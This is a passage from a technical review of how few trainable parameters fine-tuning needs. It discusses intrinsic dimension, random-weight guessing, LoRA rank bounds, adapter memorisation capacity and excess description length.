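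Their results for small networks show how a low value can arise without pretraining. A "student" network with one hidden layer of M units learns to copy a "teacher" with R units, from unlimited examples with n inputs each. They prove that the intrinsic dimension lies between R(n − 2) + M and R(n + 1) + M. With 100 inputs, 1,000 student units and five teacher units, the student has 102,000 weights but an intrinsic dimension of only 1,490 to 1,505. Doubling the number of teacher units adds about 500. The intrinsic dimension is low because the target is simple and the student has many redundant weights, and it would be just as low for a student with no earlier training.

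Araya and colleagues also note that the value Li and colleagues proposed to measure depends on the data, the architecture and the optimisation method, among other things. A slice may contain a solution that the optimiser never finds. When Cheng and colleagues switched from AdamW, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, to gradient descent with momentum, the convolutional classifier needed 1.6 to 2 times as many directions. The fully connected network showed no difference. Varying the loss tolerance over a twentyfold range changed the thresholds by factors of 1.3 to 2.6.

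The d90 can depend even more on how well the reference model was trained. Cheng and colleagues found thresholds of about 6,000 to 11,000 directions for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights. They then retrained the full network, which served as the reference, under conditions closer to those of the subspace runs. Its loss fell so much that none of the subspaces in the original experiment could reach the new target. Small differences between published d90 values are therefore weak evidence of differences between the models themselves.

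### Finding improvements by guessing

Gan and Isola's noise experiments measure a different kind of abundance, the solution density. This is the probability that random noise in the weights improves a model's score by at least some margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ₀ + σξ) ≥ s(θ₀) + m ]

Here s is the score on a task, ξ is a vector of independent normal random numbers, and σ sets the size of the change, 0.005 in their main measurements. The margin matters because, for a smooth score with any slope, about half of all sufficiently tiny random changes improve it. Whenever a step in one direction lowers the score, the opposite step raises it.

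A problem can have a low intrinsic dimension without a high density of good solutions. Suppose a random guess in the ten-sum problem has a one-in-ten chance of getting each sum close enough. It will get all ten close enough about once in ten billion tries, yet a random ten-dimensional slice contains an exact solution with probability one, and gradient descent can find it. Networks with random weights can also have a low intrinsic dimension while guessing is hopeless. High density is a much stronger condition, but Gan and Isola apply it to a weaker target, since a guess only has to beat the starting model by the margin rather than reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score.

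Gan and Isola measured this density in Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and it rose with model size at every margin they report. The successful changes also became more specialised, and those that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Gan and Isola used these findings to build a training method called RandOpt, which tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeps the 50 models that score best on a small set of examples, and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With the same training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. Many of these comparisons gave RandOpt an advantage, because the other models gave only one answer per question. When every method could use voting, they all improved.

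How well guessing works depends heavily on pretraining. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, RandOpt's accuracy stayed near zero for untrained models of every size. Among pretrained models, RandOpt didn't help GPT-2, which has 0.1 billion weights, and gave only small gains at 0.5 billion, but accuracy rose rapidly from about 1.5 billion. This is good evidence that pretraining changes the region around the weights, but weaker evidence about mechanisms for arithmetic, since an untrained model also can't read the question or write a legible answer.

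### Format, voting and arithmetic

Some of RandOpt's gains come from fixing the format of answers rather than solving more problems. Gan and Isola broke down the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, where RandOpt reached 86.7% accuracy. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model had found the right number but was marked wrong because of its format. RandOpt's vote corrected a wrong answer on another 12.3% and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 0.7%.

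These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict marking scheme. Elsewhere, the paper gives its score as 79.8%, which RandOpt raises to 87.1%. That total gain of 7.3 points is smaller than the 12.3 points credited to reasoning alone, so the split depends heavily on how the baseline is set up. The comparison also uses one answer from the original model but the votes of 50 altered models, so it doesn't show how many extra problems any single altered model could solve.

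Dufour and colleagues separated these effects. On Countdown, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 66.6% with a single answer and 91.7% with RandOpt. Sampling varied answers from the unchanged model and taking a majority vote gave 92.1%. Merging altered models into one by averaging their weights gave only 68.4%. For weaker models, choosing the best altered versions still mattered. These results don't rule out useful structure around the pretrained weights, but the gain on this task doesn't require it.

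For each of 18 models, Gröger and colleagues kept the best 20 of 300 random changes and tested them on new GSM8K problems. On average, only a fifth of the 20 still beat the original model, and for 6 of the models none did. Many of the changes that look good in a small search may therefore have scored well by luck on the problems used to select them.

Dufour and colleagues' findings weaken the geometric explanation but strengthen the case for reuse on these tasks. Adding random biases to the unchanged model's output scores, then selecting and voting, raised OLMo's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%. This added no new mechanism to the weights, so the model must already have been able to produce correct solutions to many of the problems it had got wrong.

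### Guessing the rest of a curve

Language models are too complicated to show exactly why good solutions become dense, so Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. They pretrained one version on waves, straight lines and other shapes, pretrained another only on straight lines, and gave a third no pretraining. They showed each network the beginning of a straight line and applied 1,000 small random changes to its weights.

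The changes hardly affected the untrained network's predictions, none of which came close to the line. The network trained only on lines was already nearly perfect, so the changes couldn't improve it. The changes made the network pretrained on the mixture produce many different continuations. These followed the kinds of curve it had learned, and some fitted the line well.

This is the clearest case in which reuse seems to make search easier. The network had learned to continue straight lines, and random changes altered which continuation it gave. But because the pretraining mixture included straight lines, the example doesn't show whether random changes could also find a kind of curve absent from pretraining. The comparison with the line-only network also shows that more relevant knowledge doesn't always mean a higher density of improvements, since that density is zero if the model already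 does the task perfectly.

### Do a few stiff directions dominate fine-tuning?

Evolution strategies also use random changes to the weights, but they combine them over many steps. At each step, the method scores a group of randomly altered models and moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. In practice, about 30 altered models are enough, even when the model has billions of weights. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because a small set of stiff directions governs most of the improvement, and this set doesn't grow in proportion to the model. Many different random changes would then have similar useful components along those directions.

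To test this, they made 240 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They calculated how much the best of N changes improved scores on tests of grade-school mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. For every model size, the gains levelled off when N reached about 30 to 40, if the changes were small enough.

This result rules out a steep rise in the number of guesses needed for larger models, but it is weak evidence for a few stiff directions. If the score changed linearly with the weights, the effects of random changes would follow a normal distribution whatever the number of dimensions. On average, the best of 10 draws would be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 would be 2.0, and the best of 50 would be 2.2, so the curve would flatten in the same way even with no stiff directions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge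 that such diminishing returns are generic. They also picked the best changes and measured their gains on the same questions, which favors changes that scored well by chance, and they did not measure the curvature directly.

Liang and colleagues base a second argument on the way training scores often rise and then fall. In their model, training quickly makes the available gains along the stiff directions, while random errors slowly accumulate along the flat ones. A simple simulation with 16 stiff directions out of 128 reproduces the pattern, which shows that this kind of landscape is sufficient to produce it, although they note that other features of a landscape could contribute.

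Evolution strategies can work even when every altered model scores worse than the original. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, report cases in which this happened, yet the model being altered steadily improved. Curvature can explain this. Suppose that random movement along stiff directions lowers every altered model's score by about two points, while differences in the useful components of the changes shift the scores by only a few tenths of a point. The changes that lower the score least still point towards an improvement, and averaging many of them keeps the useful part and cancels much of the rest. So efficient search near the pretrained weights doesn't imply that good solutions are dense there.

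### Reuse as a cause of cheap search

Geometry explains how a few random directions can be enough to reach a good solution, and reuse is one possible reason why the geometry is so favourable. In terms of the bound, a model that only has to strengthen a working mechanism may start close to a solution and need to be exactly right in only a few directions.

A low intrinsic dimension can have other causes. The student network had a low intrinsic dimension because its teacher was simple. The image classifiers needed fewer directions after a few steps of training on the task itself. Forming a new connection between existing parts, as in the OR-to-XOR network, may also require only a small change to the weights.

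The shape of the loss landscape around a pretrained model fits several of these explanations. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes this landscape as a basin. A model keeps its basic capabilities while its weights stay inside the basin and loses them all if they leave. Fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for abilities such as mathematics and coding. This would help training in random subspaces, because an update could move the weights far without destroying what the model can already do. But a small basin for mathematics could lie inside the larger one whether its solutions strengthen an existing mechanism or complete a new one.

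If search needs few guesses mainly because good solutions reuse existing mechanisms, it should need many more to find abilities that the pretrained model lacks. Gan and Isola found that the gains from guessing levelled off as they increased the number of guesses and the size of the model. They suggest that further progress may require moving farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be rare. They leave open how far guessing can take a model beyond its existing abilities.

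## Few trainable parameters in networks without pretraining

Premise 3 is that building a new mechanism takes many degrees of freedom. One can test it by restricting an untrained network's training to a few parameters and seeing what it can still learn. Gan and Isola had no success guessing weights near untrained ones, but gradient descent in a random subspace does much better.

### Random subspaces from random weights

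Li and colleagues trained randomly initialized networks to recognize handwritten digits (MNIST), sort small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and control simulated machines. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A convolutional network, such as LeNet, applies the same small filters across the image.

| Task | Network | Weights | d90 |
|---|---|---|---|
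| Balancing a pole on a cart | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Digits | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| Digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| Photographs | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Photographs | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Playing Pong from the screen image | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |

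An untrained network can learn to read digits with about as few random directions as the 322 that RoBERTa-Large needed for MRPC. The digit target is also more demanding. Full training scores about 99% on digits and a constant answer about 11%, so reaching 90% of the full score closes 89% of the gap between them, compared with about 59% on MRPC. Even fewer directions can be enough. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained from random weights to satisfy a physical equation reached the same loss in a ten-dimensional random subspace as when every weight could change, though more slowly.

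The number of directions is more informative than their share of the weights. Li and colleagues measured 20 fully connected networks on the digits. The largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33. Adding weights therefore reduced the share without making the task easier. In pretrained language models, by contrast, d90 tends to fall as size increases. This difference is modest evidence that the fall comes from what larger models learn, although the digit networks were tiny and had a different architecture.

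These networks can be trained in few directions partly because of how they were designed. LeNet's filters build in the assumptions that neighboring pixels belong together and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. Removing both local filters and shared weights raised the number of directions needed for 90% accuracy on digits (d90) from 290 to 2,000, and the number needed for 45% accuracy on photographs from 1,000 to 35,000. Scrambling the pixels of every digit in the same way raised LeNet's d90 to 1,400 but left the fully connected network's at 750, because that network's design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbors.

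Harder tasks need far more directions. LeNet scored only 58% on photographs, and 2,900 directions were enough to reach 90% of that score. A 20-layer ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, needed 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own, much higher score. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, a network with 1.2 million weights scored 34% with 500,000 directions and 55.5% with full training.

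Random labels caused the largest increase in the number of directions needed. Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of 50,000 digit images, so the network could only memorize them, and measured accuracy on those same images. A network that needed 750 directions for the real labels needed 190,000 for the shuffled ones, or 3.8 per label. Neither network was pretrained, so the difference arose because shuffling removed the rule that the real labels follow. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for arbitrary content, such as a list of unrelated facts, but fails for a simple rule that suits the architecture.

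### Rescaling features that nobody trained

One can also keep the random weights frozen and train only a small part of the network. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, did this with image classifiers. BatchNorm standardizes each feature, multiplies it by a trained number γ and adds another trained number β. They trained only γ and β and froze everything else.

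In a 110-layer ResNet with 1.7 million weights, training only these 8,300 numbers gave 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Full training gave 93.3% and guessing gives 10%, so the restricted network closed 71% of the gap between guessing and full training. Training switched off some features by bringing between a quarter and a third of the γ values close to zero. Setting those values to exactly zero left accuracy unchanged.

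This is literally reweighting, since the trained parameters only rescale and shift existing features. But those features are random, so even an update that only reweights existing features need not reuse anything a network has learned.

Accuracy also depends heavily on which parameters are trained. When Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per feature instead of the two BatchNorm parameters, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 points lower. They had to train 8 to 16 ordinary weights per feature to match the accuracy of training BatchNorm alone. Comparing parameter counts between methods as different as LoRA, TinyLoRA and random subspaces is therefore risky.

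### Algorithms in random transformers

Language models are transformers, and small random transformers can do more than one might expect. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the two middle layers at random values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a prediction. The width is the number of entries in each vector.

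| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Judging whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

These updates are small only relative to the size of the network. Modular addition takes roughly 400,000 trained parameters at width 1,024, which is under 2% of the network but more than a thousand times the 322 for RoBERTa-Large.

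The solutions looked much like those of fully trained networks. The embeddings for modular addition arranged the numbers in circles, and the attention patterns for finding a value resembled those previously seen in trained models. The solutions also lay in a small subspace, though of the activations rather than the weights. For modular addition, ten directions out of 1,024 accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings and 45% after the second layer, compared with 42% and 14% in the fully trained network. The ten most variable units accounted for only about 3%, so the computation used few directions but was spread across many units. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection, because the trained embeddings steer the activations into a subspace where the random layers already perform the required computation.

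Training a few parameters in a random network works only for computations that fit in a few dimensions. When Zhong and Andreas trained random transformers to imitate other random transformers, the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network increased from 12 to 16 to 32. Random transformers also stored 0.41 bits of arbitrary information per trained parameter, compared with 2.88 for fully trained ones.

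On simple children's stories, a transformer with random layers and about ten million trained parameters wrote text that was mostly grammatical but made no sense. Its loss was 2.64, compared with 1.35 after full training. A fully trained network with 0.7 million parameters did about as well as the random one. Random layers therefore helped least on language, which makes it harder to dismiss a fine-tuning result with a few hundred parameters as something any large network could do.

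### The rank that a random network needs

Low rank doesn't require pretraining either, as Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved. They asked what rank LoRA needs to turn one network into another. Take a frozen, fully connected network with L layers and a target network with fewer layers, L*, both of width D. Let M be L/L*, rounded down. If both networks have random weights, then with probability one there are updates of rank R that make the frozen network compute exactly the same function as the target whenever

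R ≥ D/M

The proof uses M frozen layers to reproduce each target layer. Large biases, which must also be trainable here, keep every unit in the first M − 1 of these layers active. Those layers then act as matrix multiplications, so the weights of all M layers multiply out to a single matrix. A rank-R change to each of the M matrices can change their product by a matrix of rank up to RM. Since no D × D matrix has rank above D, RM ≥ D is enough to produce any target layer.

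Suppose the width is 1,024, the target has two layers and the frozen network has 64. Then M is 32, and rank 32 is enough. If the frozen network has 2,048 layers instead, M is 1,024 and rank one is enough. In both cases the updates contain about 4.2 million numbers, twice the target's 2.1 million weights. A deep network can therefore acquire an entirely new function through rank-one updates, but the total number of trained parameters doesn't fall.

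For a frozen network that isn't random, the required rank depends on the difference between each target layer and the product of the frozen layers that replace it. If that difference has low rank, a smaller update is enough. The required rank therefore reflects how close the weights are, which is different from whether the networks share mechanisms. For example, shuffling the order of a network's hidden units preserves its function and all its mechanisms, but the old and new weight matrices will usually differ by a matrix of nearly full rank.

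Zeng and Lee prove that updates of rank D/2, where D is the model's width, are enough for a transformer to match any target transformer with the same number of layers, in a simplified architecture without skip connections. At a width of 4,096, that is rank 2,048, far above the ranks that work in fine-tuning. But this rank is sufficient for copying any target exactly, so a useful task may need much less. The theorem also shows only that suitable updates exist, not that training will find them. In small experiments with fully connected networks, gradient descent stopped at an error of about 10⁻⁴, while the constructed updates reached 10⁻⁸.

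### Low-rank training of language models from random weights

Zeng and Lee also trained LoRA updates on both the pretrained RoBERTa-base and a copy with random weights, a control that fine-tuning studies usually lack. The table shows accuracy with rank two, next to the score for always giving the most common answer. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another.

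| Task | Constant answer | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 51% | 77.5% | 95.0% |
| QQP | 63% | 76.1% | 89.1% |
| QNLI | 51% | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| RTE | 53% | 54.2% | 78.0% |
| MRPC | 68% | 69.1% | 89.2% |

On MRPC, 207 trainable parameters were enough for the pretrained RoBERTa-Large, but training tens of thousands improved the random network's score by about one point. Tripling the rank added at most 2.4 points on any of these tasks. The random network learned something about sentiment, perhaps because single words such as "terrible" often indicate the sentiment.

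The contrast shows how much pretraining helps, but not how much of that help comes from lowering the required dimension. Measuring that would also require the random network's score when all its weights are trained. MRPC has far too few examples to learn English from, so training all the weights might not do much better than LoRA. Giving the same answer every time could then be enough to reach 90% of the full-training score.

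Training on a large body of text removes this shortage of data, and several groups have tried it with low-rank methods. *LaX* (2025) replaced every linear layer in Llama-like models of 60 million to one billion weights with a low-rank one. It notes that purely low-rank architectures often perform worse, and proposes extra connections that recover some of the lost performance. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, 2026) compared five low-rank methods with ordinary pretraining in models of up to 350 million weights. Even when two models predicted text about equally well, they ended up in different parts of the loss landscape, and their activations in later layers diverged as training went on.

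None of these methods trains a single small adapter on a frozen random model, so none is equivalent to LoRA fine-tuning. Some build the whole network from low-rank layers, while others compress the gradients or apply a series of low-rank updates that can add up to a high-rank one. The results suggest that rank limits matter more when a model has to learn a language from scratch than when it has already been pretrained on one, but they don't show how few trainable parameters would be enough.

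### What an unpretrained control can show

Untrained networks can also have a low intrinsic dimension, so the evidence has to come from comparing them with pretrained ones. If a task can be learned by training 300 parameters when starting from pretrained weights, but takes 300,000 when starting from random weights, pretraining must have supplied something that reduces the number needed.

A fair comparison of networks with and without pretraining would use the same architecture, data and target score, and train the same parts of the network. The results for digit recognition (750) and paraphrase detection (322) differ in all of these. They refute the general claim that so few trainable parameters are enough only after pretraining, but they can't be used to measure how much pretraining contributes. Aghajanyan and colleagues' RoBERTa checkpoints come closer to a fair comparison but provide little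 evidence about the earliest stage of pretraining, which matters most here. A synthetic task that both kinds of network can master, such as modular addition, would avoid this problem.

The result of such a comparison also depends on which parts of the network are trained. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested whether pretrained transformers represent who did what to whom in a sentence. When the layers were frozen and the embeddings were trained, the pretrained models scored 12 to 19 points higher than random ones on F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong and missing answers. When all but one of the embeddings were also frozen, the gap at the two larger model sizes was only 3 to 4 points. The paper concludes that the first comparison had mixed what the layers encode with what training the embeddings adds.

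Even if a fair comparison found a large difference between networks with and without pretraining, it would not show whether pretraining supplied a mechanism for the task, parts for building one, or just word vectors that aren't random.

### Selecting random features and reusing learned mechanisms

A defender of the inference can reply that a wide random network contains a vast number of random features, some of which will be useful by chance. Zhong and Andreas describe some algorithmic capabilities as present before training. On this view, a small update to a random network also works by reuse, and premise 3 still holds.

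The problem with this reply is that picking a function out of a random pool can take as much information as writing it from scratch. A function of three yes-or-no inputs has eight possible input combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. In a pool drawn evenly from them, the right one turns up about once in 256, so identifying it takes 8 bits, the same as listing its eight outputs. With ten inputs there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, and no network is wide enough to contain a useful share of them. But if pretraining has left a working circuit for the function among 1,000 others, identifying it takes about 10 bits, whether the function has three inputs or ten.

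Real random networks are more likely to compute simple functions than complex ones, and their architecture makes some kinds of function more likely than others. This is why a random transformer can perform as well as it does. That advantage comes from the network's design, though, and doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

Selection also depends on having many random features to choose from. Frankle and colleagues' classifiers improved from 48% to 82% accuracy as they went from 14 layers to 866. At width 16, the random transformer failed at modular addition while a fully trained one scored 97%, so a learned mechanism can fit in a network that has too few random features to select from. Which random features a network gets doesn't seem to matter much, since the wide transformers solved all four tasks consistently across ten random draws.

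Disabling a learned mechanism, by contrast, damages something the model can already do, even before fine-tuning. A random network has no ability to damage until training has selected features and put them to use. If both cases counted as reuse, premise 3 could be kept, but the conclusion would no longer tell us anything about pretraining or latent capabilities.

*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) compared pretrained weights with random ones and also searched for a particular learned component. Bektursun froze one layer of Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google, and trained new input and output parts around it to control a simulated robot arm that moves cubes. The arm succeeded 60% of the time on average when the frozen layer had its pretrained weights, and about 1% of the time when it had random weights. Two of the three runs with pretrained weights did very well, and the third failed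 completely.

One attention head in that layer linked repeated words in English text unusually strongly. Disabling it in a trained robot controller cut the success rate from 63% to 10%, while disabling another head in the same layer cut it only to 47%. Over five runs, disabling the first head did 1.8 times as much damage on average. This is much better evidence of reuse than a parameter count, since the head had an identifiable function before the controller was trained. It still isn't clear that the head serves the same function in the controller, because across the whole layer, the heads that matched English words most strongly were not the ones the controller relied on most.

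## How many bits an update carries

The number of trained parameters doesn't measure how much information an update contains, because one parameter can hold many bits or few, depending on its precision and how much of that precision the network can use. For example, picking one of 1,000 learned circuits takes about ten bits, however many parameters encode the choice. Counting bits avoids this problem and sets a firm limit on how much information fine-tuning can add.

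### Thirteen numbers, 208 bits

Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. Before training, they fixed everything else needed to rebuild the tuned model, including the pretrained weights and the random matrices. Training could therefore reach at most 2²⁰⁸ different models, about 4 × 10⁶².

With at most 2²⁰⁸ reachable models, fine-tuning can't reliably store a large table of new facts. Suppose someone decides 1,000 yes-or-no facts by tossing coins after pretraining. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, so the chance that any reachable model gets every fact right is at most 2²⁰⁸/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁷⁹². Even if the reachable models covered the possible tables as evenly as possible, the best one would typically get about 760 of the 1,000 facts right, compared with 500 for guessing.

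But 208 bits are plenty for a short procedure. This line of Python finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b:

`while b:a,b=b,a%b`

The Python line `while b:a,b=b,a%b` finds the greatest common divisor of a and b. It replaces the pair with the second number and the remainder of the division, and repeats this until the remainder is zero. The line has 17 characters, which take 136 bits. It can be this short because the Python interpreter supplies loops, assignment and remainders, so the line only has to specify the order in which to use them. Similarly, a model with 1,000 circuits has 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, and 208 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, including a sequence the model might never have run before.

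A particular set of 13 trained numbers may not be able to reach the sequence a task needs, because the experimenter chose the directions at random. The argument shows only that the update's small size doesn't rule out reaching it. The bit count therefore doesn't support premise 3, that a new mechanism takes many degrees of freedom, unless the mechanism has a lot of arbitrary content.

For somewhat larger updates, the limit on bits is too weak to rule out even memorising the training labels. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers for MRPC, which at 16 bits each hold about 3,300 bits, about as much information as the labels of the 3,700 training pairs. The model's accuracy on unseen pairs, not the size of the update, shows that it learned more than a list of answers.

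### How much of the room an update can use

Networks don't use all 16 bits of a trained number. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Each token came from a set of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits, and each sequence contained 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so if a trained model can encode a sequence in 200 bits, it must have stored the other 504.

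In a model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight and LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Rank-one adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits, and these figures were still rising when training stopped. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar limit for whole models, about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

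If TinyLoRA's parameters also stored about 2 to 3.4 bits each, 13 of them would store 26 to 44 bits. A random eight-digit identifier contains 26.4 bits, so the update could hold about one. This estimate is rough because storage depends on where the parameters act. At nearly equal size, adapters on feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on attention layers. Prompt tuning, which trains vectors placed before the input, stored only 0.19 bits per parameter.

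An adapter's storage capacity does not depend on whether the model was pretrained. In an initial comparison, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a randomly initialised model and 2.80 on a pretrained one. Tan and colleagues traced the difference to the random model's output scores, which were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. When they let training adjust one extra number that multiplied all the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

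An adapter's ability to store a lot is therefore not evidence that it reuses anything. The result is also a reason for caution about the comparisons in the previous section. If a random network does badly, the cause may be a frozen scale that one more trained number would correct, rather than a lack of learned features.

### One bit per attempt

The amount of information in the training signal also limits what an update can learn. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of the target text carries information. In reinforcement learning, the model usually gets a single reward for a whole answer, which Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates at about one bit per attempt. With 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, training supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters, more than enough to store that information.

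The argument depends on the form of the update. For each attempt, the update to the weights is a direction that depends only on the model's own answer, multiplied by the advantage, which is how far the reward was above or below average. Only the advantage depends on whether the answer was right. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

This fits the finding that rank-one LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. The researchers used Llama because Qwen's pretraining had included data that improve mathematical performance, which makes it harder to measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning alone. In supervised training on large datasets, however, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning, and those with lower rank fell behind sooner. From that point on they learned more slowly,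 but their loss did not hit a fixed floor.

The limit of one bit per attempt explains why a rank-one update is enough, but not why 13 numbers are enough. One attempt at each of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems could supply up to 7,500 bits, 36 times what the 13 numbers can hold. If this small update does nearly as well as a large one, most of those bits must be redundant or unnecessary for the task.

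The estimate is also of little use for predicting which content an update will store. Tan and colleagues tested this by putting secret codes in the training data of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The codes appeared only as correct answers to certain questions, so the model couldn't work them out. Supervised training with a rank-four adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning with the same adapter stored none. The model never produced a correct eight-digit code, so it never got a reward for one. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the data, it produced at most 10 correct answers in 1,536 attempts.

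The model could already do three-digit addition 77% of the time, and both methods raised this to about 94% or slightly more. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. So reinforcement learning did store details of answers that the model often gave.

This supports the view that reinforcement learning strengthens what a model can already produce, but the final mechanism may not have been there from the start. Training can reward a slightly better method, which makes a still better one more likely to appear, and so on. Each step strengthens something the model has just produced, yet the final method may be one the original model would almost never have used. A model can't learn an eight-digit code in steps like this, because a partly correct code gets no reward.

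### Excess description length

The measures so far count what an update could hold or what training could supply. Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much information a model takes from its training examples and can use on new ones. Donoway and colleagues define it for n training examples as

EDL = ℓ₀(y₁) + ℓ₁(y₂) + … + ℓₙ₋₁(yₙ) − nL

Here ℓᵢ₋₁(yᵢ) is the loss on label i, in bits, just before the model trains on it. L is the final model's average loss on unseen examples.

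The sum is the length in bits of a message that conveys the labels from a sender who has them all to a receiver who has only the inputs. Both start with the same pretrained model and use the same training method. The sender encodes the first label with the model's predictions, which takes a number of bits equal to the loss. Both then train on the example and go on to the next. At the end, the receiver has the same fine-tuned model as the sender, although the sender never transmitted any weights. Subtracting nL, the number of bits that n labels would still take after training, leaves the part of the message that improved the model's predictions in general.

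Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each taking one bit to encode at the start of training and 0.1 bits at the end. If the loss drops suddenly after ten examples, the message takes 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits. Subtracting the 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits that the labels would take at the final loss gives an EDL of 9 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, the labels average 0.55 bits each, so the message takes 550 bits and the EDL is 450 bits. Both models start and end with the same loss, so comparing their scores before and after training would show no difference between them.

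EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model, so the difference between 9 and 450 bits isn't enough to classify the first case as elicitation and the second as teaching. With a learning rate a tenth as high, the sudden drop in the 9-bit case might come after 100 examples instead of ten. The EDL would then be 90 bits with the same model and data.

### Random labels, rare inputs and missing parts

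Donoway and colleagues use five toy models to show what EDL does and doesn't measure. In the simplest, the labels are random coin tosses. Sending 1,000 of them takes 1,000 bits, and each new one still takes one bit after training, so the EDL is zero, even if the model memorises every training label. Under Tan and colleagues' measure, those memorised labels would count as 1,000 bits, and Li and colleagues had to train far more directions to fit random labels than real ones. A large update full of new content can therefore have a low EDL if none of that content helps with new examples.

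In another toy model, 1,024 rules are equally plausible, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain input. A learner that averages over all the rules gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. If the answer is "yes", the label carries ten bits of information, which is enough to identify the rule. Donoway and colleagues suggest that elicitation may work similarly, in that the model already has several skills that might fit the task and one example shows which to use.

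They also state that a learner can get more information about the rule from a label than the label's entropy, which is the average number of bits it carries. This is possible for one surprising label, as in the example, but not on average. In the example, the answer is "no" in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, and a "no" eliminates only one rule. Finding one rule among 1,024 therefore takes at least ten yes-or-no labels on average. A worked solution several sentences long could be enough by itself, because it contains many more bits.

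If a new rule saves one bit on 1% of inputs, it saves only 0.01 bits per example on average, so 1,000 examples can contribute at most ten bits of EDL. A model could therefore gain an entirely new capability for rare inputs with an EDL close to that of the sudden drop above. This matters for safety testing because the capabilities of most concern may apply to very few inputs.

For teaching, Donoway and colleagues imagine a task with many separate parts. Suppose it has 100, each example teaches one part chosen at random, and knowing a part saves one bit whenever it comes up. After n examples the expected EDL is about

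100 × [1 − (1 + n/100)e^(−n/100)]

| Examples | Total EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 179 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

Early examples add little because most of the test still concerns material the model hasn't been trained on. The EDL per example then rises to a peak and falls as examples start to repeat what the model has already learned. Donoway and colleagues treat such a rise as a sign of teaching, whereas in elicitation the EDL per example should fall from the start.

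But the formula has no term for what the model knew before. The curve would be the same if the model already had 100 separate skills and needed one example to bring out each. The rise shows that the task has many parts, but only further evidence can show whether those parts are new.

The last toy model separates format from capability. A model may quickly learn to begin its answers with a set phrase, which saves bits early in training and can hide a slower change in its ability to find the answer. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. Format was probably also part of the reason the untuned model scored low in the GSM8K experiments with TinyLoRA.

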